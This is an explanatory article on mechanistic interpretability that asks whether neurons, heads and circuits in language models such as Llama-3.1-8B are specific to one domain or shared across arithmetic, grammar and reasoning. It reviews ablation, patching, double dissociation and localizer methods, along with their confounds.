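# Are the mechanisms found inside neural networks specific to one domain or shared across many?

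## What it means for a mechanism to be selective or general

Mechanistic interpretability studies which internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs and what each part contributes. Researchers usually start with a single task, look for a small group of parts that are necessary for it, and name the group after the task, such as "the addition neurons". Evidence from one task is not enough to justify such a name, because the same neurons might also be used for subtraction, sums spelled out in words, program code, or nearly everything the network does.

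In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) singled out 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter language model. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's accuracy on sums of two numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. Accuracy also fell on questions such as which day comes three days after Friday (from 92% to 41%), and on similar questions about months (81% to 37%) and the hour of the day (93% to 51%). These questions require addition but contain no plus sign, so the neurons serve more than written arithmetic. Whether they also serve subtraction is open, because Feucht and colleagues left out questions that count backwards, such as the month four months before July. They also studied no other model.

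A domain here is a family of tasks that seem to need the same kind of computation, such as grammar, arithmetic, or social reasoning. The question is whether a given part of a network serves one domain, several related ones, or almost all of them.

### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream.

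Two kinds of component add to it. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's, for instance from "August" to the end of the question. An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, write the output of such a block as

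y = Σᵢ Hᵢ Vᵢ, with Hᵢ = σ(x · Kᵢ).

Here x is the vector that enters the block, Kᵢ is the pattern neuron i responds to, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Hᵢ is the neuron's activation, a single number, and Vᵢ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to Hᵢ. (In Llama, the activation is the product of two such pattern matches.) One can therefore know what activates a neuron without knowing what it adds to the residual stream.

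A direction is a vector in activation space along which some property varies. In Llama, Feucht and colleagues found pairs of directions that form planes in which a sum appears as an angle. In one of these planes, the angle completes a full turn every ten numbers, like the hand of a ten-hour clock, so it gives the sum's last digit.

Neurons are part of a model's architecture, but features have to be learned. To find them, a researcher trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, point out that this training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations, which is not the same as capturing the computation.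 A related tool, the transcoder, imitates what an MLP block does to its input. Here, "unit" means any part that can be singled out, whether a head, block, neuron or feature.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is a small set of units, with or without the connections between them, that accounts for a network's behaviour on a task. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) say that a circuit usually makes up no more than 5% of the model. They require it to be both necessary, meaning that performance collapses without it, and sufficient, meaning that performance holds up when everything else is removed.

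Shilov and colleagues found a very small example in Llama-3.1-8B, made up of six neurons in six different layers that favour words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Removing the six changed the model's predictions a great deal. Most predictions stayed nearly the same when the researchers kept these six, along with four neurons that are active on almost any text, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. The ten neurons were sufficient only within the six layers, since the rest of the model was running normally.

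Removing a unit's contribution is called ablation. Zero ablation sets the unit's activation to zero, but Hanna and colleagues warn that activations are seldom zero in normal use, so the damage may come from the unusual value rather than the loss of the unit. Mean ablation, which inserts the unit's average activation, is milder but can still produce an abnormal state. Activation patching avoids this problem by inserting the value that the same unit takes on another real input. To study how a verb agrees with its subject, a researcher runs the model on "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", copies one unit's activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the model's preference shifts between "are" and "is".

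Feucht and colleagues used zero ablation on their 28 neurons, and accuracy on addition fell to 24%. When they instead zeroed all the other neurons in that MLP block, roughly 14,300 of them, accuracy was still 86%, so the drop to 24% is hard to attribute to zeroing itself.

### Three separate claims

People who call a unit "specific to arithmetic" or "shared" may mean any of three things. Response selectivity means the unit is more active for one domain than for others. Causal selectivity, which several papers call specificity, means that removing the unit harms performance in one domain much more than in others. Generality means the unit performs the same function in several domains.

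None of the three implies another. Five units in a hypothetical network can illustrate this. The network answers 90% of addition questions and 90% of grammar questions correctly.

| Unit | Activity: addition / grammar | Accuracy without it: addition / grammar | What it does | Claims that hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plus-sign detector | 0.9 / 0.1 | 90% / 90% | Fires at a plus sign, but no later unit uses its output | Response selectivity |
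| Constant signal | 0.5 / 0.5 | 40% / 90% | Adds the same vector everywhere; only the addition circuit uses it | Causal selectivity |
| Copier | 0.5 / 0.5 | 50% / 50% | Carries an earlier item to the end of the prompt in both domains | Generality |
| Copier with a backup | 0.5 / 0.5 | 40% / 90% | The same as the copier, but in grammar another unit can take over | Causal selectivity and generality |
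| Double-duty unit | 0.5 / 0.5 | 50% / 50% | Marks sums that end in 5 in addition, and plural subjects in grammar | None |

The constant signal and the copier with a backup have identical numbers, and so do the copier and the double-duty unit. Even careful recording of activity and removal of units cannot distinguish the members of either pair. To establish generality, one has to examine what a unit computes, for instance by moving activations from one domain into the other.

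Feucht and colleagues did this too, inserting the part of the residual stream that carries the answer to 6+8 into a question about months. They predicted the answer "February", the 14th month counting from January. In these month questions, the model gave the predicted answer about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly. In the other direction, the state from "six months after August" made the model complete an unrelated sum with 14. These reverse swaps gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, including answers that were exactly 100 too high. If the activations had meant different things in sums and dates, the swaps should have produced nonsense.

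Finding the same neurons in two settings is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than finding the same function. Naganna and colleagues located the neurons that matter for arithmetic in bare symbols, in word problems and in Python code, kept those common to all three, and labelled each by the number patterns that activate it most, such as operands in a certain range or results with a certain remainder. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons got exactly the same labels in all three formats. That is a strict test, since a neuron can carry several labels, and between any two formats the sets of labels overlapped by 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

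### The double dissociation

Suppose removing a group of units makes a network fail at addition but leaves its grammar intact. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a single dissociation. The units may be specific to addition, or any damage may hurt addition more than grammar. A sum has one right answer among many numbers, while a verb ending may have only two candidates and plenty of cues. Damasceno (2010), in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders*, makes the same point about patients, who may fail one task and pass another because the second is easier.

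In the case of the 28 neurons, accuracy fell by 70 percentage points on addition and 51 on weekdays. These drops do not measure damage on the same scale, because a guess is right about one time in two hundred for a sum and one time in seven for a weekday. The larger drop on addition is therefore not enough to show that the neurons matter slightly more for that task.

A double dissociation addresses the more mundane explanation. It requires a second group of units with the opposite effect, so that removing the addition units harms addition but not grammar, and removing the grammar units harms grammar but not addition. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the idea in 1955. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the textbook example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension.

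It works because of a short argument that *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* credits to Schmidt and Biafora. Suppose that accuracy on addition, f(p), and accuracy on grammar, g(p), both depend on one common resource p, such as the general health of the network, and that neither ever improves as p falls.

1. Removing addition's units leaves the resource at some level a, and removing grammar's units leaves it at some level b.
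2. Addition is worse after the first removal, so f(a) < f(b), and hence a < b.
3. Grammar is worse after the second removal, so g(b) < g(a), and hence b < a.

These cannot both be true, so no single resource explains the results. Either removal alone would be consistent with a single resource, because f may be steep where g is flat.

A double dissociation shows that at least two things differ between the tasks, but not that the network contains an addition module and a grammar module. Suppose the invented copier, whose backup covers grammar, is joined by a second copier whose backup covers addition. Removing each in turn yields a perfect double dissociation, even though both copiers do the same job. Computer simulations of brain damage provide less artificial examples. In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, one architecture lost mainly the names of animals or mainly the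 names of artefacts, depending on the patterns it had been trained on. *Systemic neuropsychology* also points to a classical literature in which double dissociations arise in distributed networks without separable components.

An experiment that finds no harm can also be misleading. Removing any one of the six neurons in the group for "an" did almost nothing, and damage appeared only when several were removed together. Testing them one at a time would have made all six seem irrelevant.

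### Where the methods come from

Much of this reasoning comes from research on brains. A localizer is a pair of stimulus sets, one that engages an ability and one that does not. To find the regions that process language, neuroscientists scan people's brains while they read sentences and then lists of non-words, and mark the areas that respond more to the sentences. Those areas make up the language network. According to the account Hanna and colleagues summarise, this network responds to both speech and print, and in much the same way across languages, but is not involved in reasoning about other minds or in general cognitive control. Mathematics, logic and computer code instead engage the multiple-demand network, a set of regions that respond to many kinds of demanding task.

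A localizer measures only response selectivity. The neuroscientists Murphy and Woolnough (2024) object that the case for the language network relies too heavily on scanner evidence of selective response. Causal evidence from people is scarce and rarely isolates one brain area. Hobot, Klincewicz and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research*, explain that a magnetic pulse aimed at one area also reaches its neighbours and, through nerve connections, more distant areas. Stroke damage also crosses anatomical borders. Even so, some patients with severe agrammatic aphasia, a loss of grammar after brain damage, can still do arithmetic with nested structure. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) discusses this result alongside findings that point the other way, including a priming effect between the structure of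 sentences and that of arithmetic expressions. The aphasia result is also a single dissociation, so one would want patients with the reverse pattern before concluding much from it.

A brain region can also be general, supporting tasks that look unrelated by topic. Damage to one region at the back of the left parietal lobe can impair a person's ability to tell left from right, subtract 6 from 11 and understand the phrase "the father's brother". Damasceno explains this by proposing that all three tasks need spatial reasoning, which that region supplies.

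Artificial networks can develop specialised parts without anyone designing them in. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) cite two early cases in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained vision networks to recognise both faces and objects, and the networks developed a separate subnetwork for each. Yang and colleagues (2019) trained simple recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, on many tasks at once and found groups of neurons that were engaged in only one task. In brains, specialisation might save energy, since fewer neurons need to be active at a time. Artificial networks don't have this energy constraint, and Han and colleagues suggest that they specialise because learning one computation can overwrite another when the two share neurons. Han and colleagues have since looked for the same separation in language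 models across 46 tasks, and Hanna and colleagues have compared circuits for grammar with circuits for reasoning and knowledge.

### Why the answer matters

If one mechanism serves several domains, what researchers learn about it in one domain helps predict behaviour in the others. Naganna and colleagues collected problems that a model solved as Python code but failed as bare symbols. Copying the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons repaired almost none. The failures therefore came from the state of the shared neurons, not from a separate, weaker mechanism for symbols. Feucht and colleagues located errors in a similar way. On month questions that Llama got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the correct sum (30 in this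 example) was present inside the model in 63% of their interventions. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month.

Misjudging whether a mechanism is selective or general does direct harm when a developer edits a model. Disabling the 28 neurons to stop a model from adding would also break its handling of dates and times, and a test made up only of sums would never detect the damage. Conversely, an edit meant to remove an ability everywhere may remove it only in the format the developer tested.

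Monitoring raises the same problem for directions. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off a network's activations, and it could be used to flag false statements, for example. It has to work on data it wasn't trained on. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums, then steered the model by changing its activations along the directions they found. The same directions also changed answers about months, weekdays and hours. But the researchers had to amplify the signal tenfold, and although steering worked well on average, it largely failed on some prompts, such as "Three months after January". Good average results are not enough for a monitor, because it has to be right about each output.

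## Choosing the domains, the tasks and the controls

The choice of tasks can determine whether units look specialised or general. If a researcher compares sums written in digits with questions about verb endings, units that detect digits will matter for the sums but not for the verbs, so they will look specific to arithmetic even if they never add anything. If the researcher turns both tasks into yes/no questions, units that only produce the word "yes" will matter for both and will look like a general mechanism.

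### Where domains come from

One option is to take the domains from brain science. Han and colleagues sorted their 46 tasks by the brain network that supports each ability in people: 8 tasks for language, 20 for formal reasoning, 9 for physical reasoning and 9 for social reasoning. This sets the domain boundaries before anyone looks inside the model. The groupings can be unexpected. Arithmetic, logic and Python code, for example, form one domain because all three engage the multiple-demand network. But Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks have not been tested directly against brain responses, so assigning those tasks to a domain is a hypothesis.

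Human intuition is more flexible because a researcher can use it to split an ability into steps and test each one. But a model may not divide the work the way people do. Someone who calculates 6 + 2 × 5 has to see that the multiplication comes first, so this step looks like part of arithmetic. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, the circuit for this step did not group consistently with either the arithmetic or the language tasks.

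A third option is to let an algorithm cluster the tasks by how many units they share. When Han and colleagues did this, the clusters matched their four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This is good evidence for the four domains, but it isn't fully independent, because the researchers had chosen the tasks and asked for exactly four clusters. Clustering also groups tasks that are alike for uninteresting reasons, such as shared wording. It is more useful for checking domains chosen in advance than for choosing them.

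### What a minimal pair isolates

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ as little as possible but have different correct answers. For example, Han and colleagues paired "86 + 15 =" with "86 + 16 =". For each neuron, they estimated how much the model's answer depends on the difference between the neuron's activations on the two inputs. A neuron with the same activation on both inputs scores zero, even if both answers depend on it.

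Everything the two inputs have in common therefore cancels out. Both sums have a plus sign and a carry, so neurons that detect either are equally active in both. Only neurons that track the second number and the result remain. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) instead changed the sign, pairing 44 + 22 with 44 − 22. This cancels out the operands and leaves the choice of operation. Two teams using these different kinds of pairs could therefore report different sets of "arithmetic neurons" and both be right.

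Comparing "the key" with "the keys" isolates grammatical number in the same way. The comparison leaves out how the model finds the subject, because the model has to do that in both cases.

Some pairs risk leaving out the ability the task is meant to test. In one physical task, the model reads about a bottle and a brick and has to say which is easier to stack in one version and which is harder in the other. The physical facts are the same in both, so comparing the versions may miss the neurons that represent those facts and instead find neurons that distinguish "easier" from "harder". Several logic tasks raise the same problem by changing "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?". Logic and physics could then overlap because both tasks reverse a question. Other pairs change too much. In one, a flashlight is pointed at charcoal on a table or at the blade of a kitchen knife. The two versions differ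 in how the surface reflects light, but also in most of their nouns.

### Tasks that look alike without sharing a computation

Vocabulary is the most obvious confound, because social tasks mention people and feelings while physical tasks mention objects and materials. The best control is to vary wording and computation separately, so that some tasks share only the words and others share only the computation. If that is impractical, researchers can correct for similarity statistically, as Han and colleagues did, and rerun the analysis on a weak model that has learned the words but fails the tasks.

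The effect of the prompt template is harder to remove. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template of two solved examples followed by a new scenario. The template is identical in both halves of a pair, so its direct effect cancels, but units that carry information from the scenario to the answer slot remain. One can control for this by giving each task several templates and using the same template in different domains. Three of the social tasks also contain two solved examples, so one could check whether they overlap with the physical tasks more than the other social tasks do.

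Such comparisons need a baseline, because circuits vary even when the task stays the same. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), circuits from two halves of the same data shared 65–80% of their connections. Rewording the instruction changed a circuit about as much as switching to the other half, while renaming the labels in the prompt lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 25 points. Changing the template can have a much larger effect. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), two templates for subject–verb agreement gave circuits with almost no overlap in the small model GPT-2.

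The answer format can also create overlap. With one method of finding circuits, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.46 to 0.86 between a colour-copying task and two sets of science questions. These tasks need very different knowledge, but all are multiple-choice. Researchers can control for this by varying the format within each task, or at least by using the same format in every domain, so that format cannot explain why some tasks overlap more than others.

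Difficulty matters because a model that is guessing may not be using the mechanism. Han and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model got both versions right, and dropped a task for any model that did so on fewer than 60% of pairs (chance is 25%). Average accuracy was then similar across domains, between 81% and 85%. However, the filter favours easy problems and leaves different models with different tasks, from 35 of the 46 for one model to all 46 for another.

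Filtering doesn't help when a model fails most of the time. The 13 models that de Varda and colleagues tested had a median accuracy of 87.4% on sums written in digits, 36.4% on the same sums in English words and 6.8% in Italian. The researchers therefore traced the units behind whatever answers each model gave, right or wrong. This method can be used at any accuracy, but when most answers are wrong, the units it finds may not be doing arithmetic.

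### A worked example: arithmetic and grammar

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, by Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, shows how a set of tasks can deal with several of these confounds at once. Kisako and colleagues extracted circuits from five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 pairs of inputs for each of ten tasks.

| Task | Example | Answer | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
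| Symbolic arithmetic | 2 × 1 + 3 | 5 | Reference task |
| Arithmetic in number words | two times one plus three | five | Same calculation, different vocabulary |
| Word problems | Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day … | 18 | Calculation within a story |
| Spelling out | 2 × 1 + 3 | two times one plus three | Same expression, no calculation |
| Spelling out in reverse | two times one plus three | 2 × 1 + 3 | Same words, no calculation |
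| Expression parsing | 6 + 2 × 5 | 2 × 5 | Structure of an expression, no calculation |
| Sentence parsing | many students study | students | Structure of a sentence |
| Verb agreement, pronoun gender, word categories (three tasks) | The keys on the cabinet | are | Language without mathematics |

Overlap between circuits was generally low, but it was relatively high between symbolic arithmetic and arithmetic in number words, and between the two spelling tasks. Symbolic arithmetic and spelling out did not overlap much, although they start from the same expressions. If vocabulary determined the circuit, symbolic arithmetic would have overlapped more with spelling out than with arithmetic in number words.

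Overlap counts connections without regard to their importance, so Kisako and colleagues also measured cross-task faithfulness. They ran each task with another task's circuit intact and gave every other connection the value it takes on the second input of the pair. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the model given the wrong input. These are some of the scores for Qwen3-8B, with circuits that contain 2.5% of the connections:

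| Circuit taken from | Symbolic arithmetic | Number words | Spelling out | Verb agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symbolic arithmetic | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Number words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The number-word circuit performs symbolic arithmetic as well as the symbolic circuit does, which is strong evidence that this mechanism doesn't depend on notation. The arithmetic circuits are useless for verb agreement, but the agreement circuit partly works on arithmetic, recovering 0.24 compared with 0.60 for arithmetic's own circuit.

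The spelling circuit does even better on arithmetic, at 0.48, although it comes from a task without any calculation. This may be partly due to the choice of input pairs. In both tasks the second input is an entirely different expression, such as 13 − 4 + 9 in place of 2 × 12 + 3, so units that process the expression stay in both circuits. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the spelling circuits also contain unnecessary connections. When they used the smallest circuit that keeps 85% of performance on its own task, the transfer shrank.

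The two parsing tasks were the best chance of finding something that language and arithmetic share, because both require the model to work out which parts belong together. The expression circuit scored only 0.14 on sentences, and the sentence circuit 0.18 on expressions. The circuits for verb agreement, pronouns and word categories scored between 0.31 and 0.35 on expressions, even though none of those tasks involves the order of operations. A score of 0.3 on this task is therefore poor evidence of a shared mechanism, and testing randomly chosen circuits of the same size would help to show how much of that score any circuit would get. Part of the problem is that the main experiments scored only the first token of the answer, "2" rather than "2 × 5". These three circuits did worse when the researchers scored whole answers.

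The word problems are the least informative of the controls. Qwen3-8B solved only 36.8% of them and Llama-3.1-8B 11.4%. The paired problems also use the same story with different numbers, so comparing them leaves out much of the processing needed to understand the story. The circuits for symbolic arithmetic and for spelling out scored almost the same on the word problems (0.80 and 0.78), which suggests that this comparison mainly captures how the model handles numbers.

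### Uneven samples

Controls don't help if the examples come mostly from one narrow part of a domain. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied what determines whether a model recalls a fact or copies a false statement from its prompt. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the model can complete with "Apple" or "Google". In GPT-2, making two attention heads attend five times as strongly to the false answer raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. The paper calls this attention modification. A later replication calls it ablation, although it amplifies the heads' attention instead of removing it.

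Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the effect, with a rise from 5% to 46% on prompts they had refiltered. They then sorted the original prompts into 26 subject categories. Two of these, vehicles and computers, made up over half the data, and three were empty. After the intervention, the model still mostly copied the false statement in every non-empty category except vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms, where factual answers outnumbered copied ones.

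The likely reason is that product names often contain the answer. A prompt asking who makes the "Honda Aviator" includes the company's name, while a question about an actor's citizenship does not include the answer. Dotsinski and colleagues cannot be sure, because the topic and the kind of question change along with the names, and they ran this analysis only on GPT-2. A second dataset gave similar evidence, but only 228 of its prompts were usable.

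An average over an uneven sample mostly describes its largest groups. If 55% of the prompts were about cars and computers, and an intervention worked on 90% of those but none of the others, its overall success rate would be about 50%, which would look like a moderately effective general mechanism. Researchers can avoid this by sampling each subject equally, reporting results for each one separately, and checking whether the prompt gives away the answer.

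### When two tasks share only the answer

The yes/no problem from the start of this section arises even in careful experiments. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave the small model Pythia-410M strings of 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, and measured how the counts shifted its preference between "yes" and "no". Neither answer was correct. They selected eight attention heads that accounted for much of the shift, then tested the same heads on a task in ordinary language. There, the model reads sixteen reports about, for example, whether an item is open or closed, and answers whether one state has more support than the other.

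Zeroing the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for heads selected on the language task itself. Li and colleagues had mixed direct statements with negated ones ("the item is not closed") so that both state words appeared equally often and counting them could not give the answer. They had also asked each question in both directions, so a model that always said "yes" would be wrong half the time.

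Both tasks end in "yes" or "no", and Li and colleagues intervened at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The heads may therefore weigh evidence in both tasks, or they may only help to write the answer. Li and colleagues say that their results cannot distinguish the two possibilities.

A further experiment with symbols suggests that the answer words matter. Heads selected with the answers "various" and "successful" removed 77% of the effect of the counts when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". Heads selected with "cat" and "dog" removed 64% for those answers. If the original heads weighed evidence independently of the answer words, they should have removed more than 38% of the effect with "cat" and "dog".

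Two additions to the language experiment would help settle the matter. One is to select heads using "yes" and "no" answers, then test them on reports where the model must answer "open" or "closed". The other is to include a yes/no task with no evidence to weigh, such as whether Paris is in France. If removing the heads harmed that task just as much, they would probably belong to the answer step.

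## Finding units by when they are active

After choosing the tasks and controls, a researcher can find the units most simply by running a localizer on the network. A localizer measures only how selectively units respond, so a second experiment has to test whether the network needs the selected units.

### The localizer, step by step

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applies the standard localizer for the human language network to language models. The procedure has six steps.

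1. Choose two sets of stimuli. AlKhamissi and colleagues used 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, such as "umly" and "goving".
2. Record the activations. For each stimulus, they took the residual stream at the last token after every layer. A Llama model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 such units.
3. Compute a test statistic for each unit, measuring how reliably it is more active for sentences.
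4. Keep the 1% of units with the highest values, which is 1,310 units in this model.
5. Check that these units respond in the same way to new stimuli.
6. Ablate them, and compare the damage with that from ablating equally many random units.

The statistic in step 3 is Welch's t:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average activation magnitudes on the two sets, s₁² and s₂² are the variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stimuli. If a unit averages 0.8 on sentences and 0.5 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on each and 240 stimuli of each kind, t is about 11.

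Step 4 always returns 1,310 units, even if no unit in the model responds differently to sentences and non-words, so the evidence has to come from steps 5 and 6.

The units here are positions in the residual stream, not neurons in an MLP block. The residual stream is a running sum, so setting one position to zero after layer 20 deletes everything the first 20 layers wrote there. This is a harsher intervention than removing a single neuron's contribution.

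### The language network in language models

For the check on new stimuli, AlKhamissi and colleagues added scrambled sentences, which have real words but no grammar, and "Jabberwocky" sentences, which have grammar but invented content words. The brain's language regions respond most to real sentences, less to these two conditions, and least to scrambled non-words. The selected units showed a similar pattern on average across ten models, while random units did not. The selected units also responded less to equations and C++ code than to sentences.

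Ablating the top 1% of units left the models unable to write coherently. Given "The quick brown fox", Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct continued with "of An O of An O of". With random units ablated instead, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Ablating just the top 0.125% lowered scores on three language benchmarks, with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. Scores fell much more on judging whether a sentence is acceptable and whether a review is positive than on two tasks that involve drawing inferences from a text.

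The comparison with random units shows that the selected units matter more than typical ones, but not that they matter more for language than for anything else. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units can't understand its input, and so fails at every task given in words. The experiment therefore doesn't show the dissociation between language and arithmetic seen in some people with aphasia. Arithmetic written only in symbols would be a fairer test than word problems, because the units respond only weakly to equations.

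### The outlier objection

Hanna and colleagues doubt that these units form a language network. Transformers contain a few outlier neurons, with activations up to twenty times as large as others in the same layer. Models depend on them so heavily that storing their values less precisely can ruin performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that a method based on activation differences is prone to select these outliers because of their size, and that setting them to zero would damage any ability. This is one reason they prefer circuits, which are identified by estimating each connection's effect on the output.

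The random control does not resolve this objection, because AlKhamissi and colleagues drew their random units from outside the selected set. An outlier in the selected set could therefore never appear in the random one.

However, large activations alone do not give a unit a high t. If a unit's activations were all twenty times as large, the numerator and denominator would both grow twentyfold and t would stay the same. An outlier gets into the top 1% only if its response differs reliably between the two sets. That could easily happen, since sentences and non-words differ in many ways, and zeroing even a few such outliers might account for the collapse. One could test this by comparing the effects of zeroing the selected units and zeroing random units of similar magnitude.

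Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) offer a partial reply in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They applied the localizer to seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, using pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences instead of sentences and non-words. To check for outliers, they took only grammatical sentences and labelled half of them "ungrammatical". They then split this mislabelled data in two and selected units separately from each part. If outlier units were selected just because their activations are large, the same ones should have been selected both times. The two sets shared only 1.03% of their units, which is about the overlap expected by chance, since two random samples of 1% of the units would share about 1% of their members.

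This control makes it unlikely that outliers enter the set regardless of the stimuli. It can't exclude outliers that do respond to grammar, and it provides little evidence about the contrast between sentences and non-words.

### Do different kinds of agreement share units?

Kryvosheieva and colleagues asked whether a model has general-purpose grammar units or separate ones for each rule. Their main materials were 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena in English, such as agreement between a determiner and its noun ("these books" against "these book").

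They first measured how consistently the localizer finds the same units across different sets of examples. For each phenomenon, they selected the top 1% of units twice, using 500 pairs each time. The two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their units.

They then selected units on one half of the pairs, ablated them and tested the model on the other half. The model was correct when it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

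| Share of units ablated | Replacement value | Loss with selected units | Loss with random units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 1% | Mean | 7.88 | 5.82 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |

The smaller sets provide better evidence. At 0.5%, removing the selected units does more than five times as much damage as removing random ones. At 5%, removing random units does almost as much damage as removing the selected ones, presumably because removing that much of the residual stream harms the model whichever units are chosen. A large drop at 5% is therefore weak evidence about grammar, though without the random control it would have looked like the most impressive result.

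Mean ablation was meant to address the concern about zeroing, but it also narrows the gap to about two points. In five of the seven models, average activations were so close to zero that the two kinds of ablation hardly differed, so mean ablation is not an independent check for those models.

The effect also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Ablating the top 1% of units lowered Gemma's score by 20.9 points and DeepSeek's by only 0.8. Scores did not fall more on the phenomena whose units recurred most consistently, so a unit can respond reliably to a phenomenon without the model depending much on that unit.

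No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, although one in Gemma was in the top 1% for 52 of them. Agreement stood out from the rest of grammar. Each overlap below is the percentage of one set's units that also appear in the other.

| Kind of agreement | With phenomena of the same kind | 
| --- | --- |
| Determiner and noun ("these books") | 68.9% |
| Subject and verb ("the keys are") | 40.3% |
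| Anaphor and antecedent ("the girl … herself") | 23.1% |

The overlap was 15–23% between different kinds of agreement and 6–8% between agreement and other phenomena. These percentages are higher than the corresponding Jaccard indices. If two sets of equal size share a fraction s of their units, their Jaccard index is s/(2 − s), so an overlap of 40% corresponds to an index of 0.25 and one of 20% to 0.11.

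Different kinds of agreement thus share more units than chance or general grammar would explain. But some of the shared units may respond to unexpected words rather than to agreement itself. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also replaced nouns and verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which made the sentences odd but left the grammar intact. Units selected with these sentences overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%, just below the range for different kinds of agreement and above the overlap with other grammar.

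In Gemma, the pattern extends partly to other languages. Agreement units for English overlapped by 10.0% with those for Russian, but only 2.2% with those for Chinese. Across 57 languages, the more similar two languages' syntax was, the more units they shared for subject–verb agreement. For agreement in general, the evidence shows only which units respond. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did not test whether removing the units common to several kinds of agreement harms performance on all of them, and they leave this to future work.

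### Mathematics and reasoning about other minds

The localizer has worked less well for abilities other than language. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for a counterpart to the brain's multiple-demand network by comparing unit activity on hard and easy arithmetic. Removing a true counterpart should have hurt performance most on difficult mathematics problems, but this happened clearly in only three of ten models.

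For theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe or want, the researchers compared ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. Both kinds of story involve a false representation, but only the first involves a mind. Ablating the selected units had the expected effect in four of ten models. The test questions came from one benchmark for each ability.

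Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). They tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, all with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They used three benchmarks for each ability and compared the top 1% of units with two controls, random units drawn 15 times and the 1% least active during the task.

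The selected units failed this test, because removing them did not lower accuracy significantly more than the controls did across the benchmarks. On one set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units lowered accuracy significantly more than removing the selected or random ones. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, units from the mathematics localizer mattered more than units from the theory-of-mind localizer. Unlike in AlKhamissi and colleagues' scoring, the models had to write out an answer instead of assigning it a higher probability, but this doesn't explain why the least active units should matter most.

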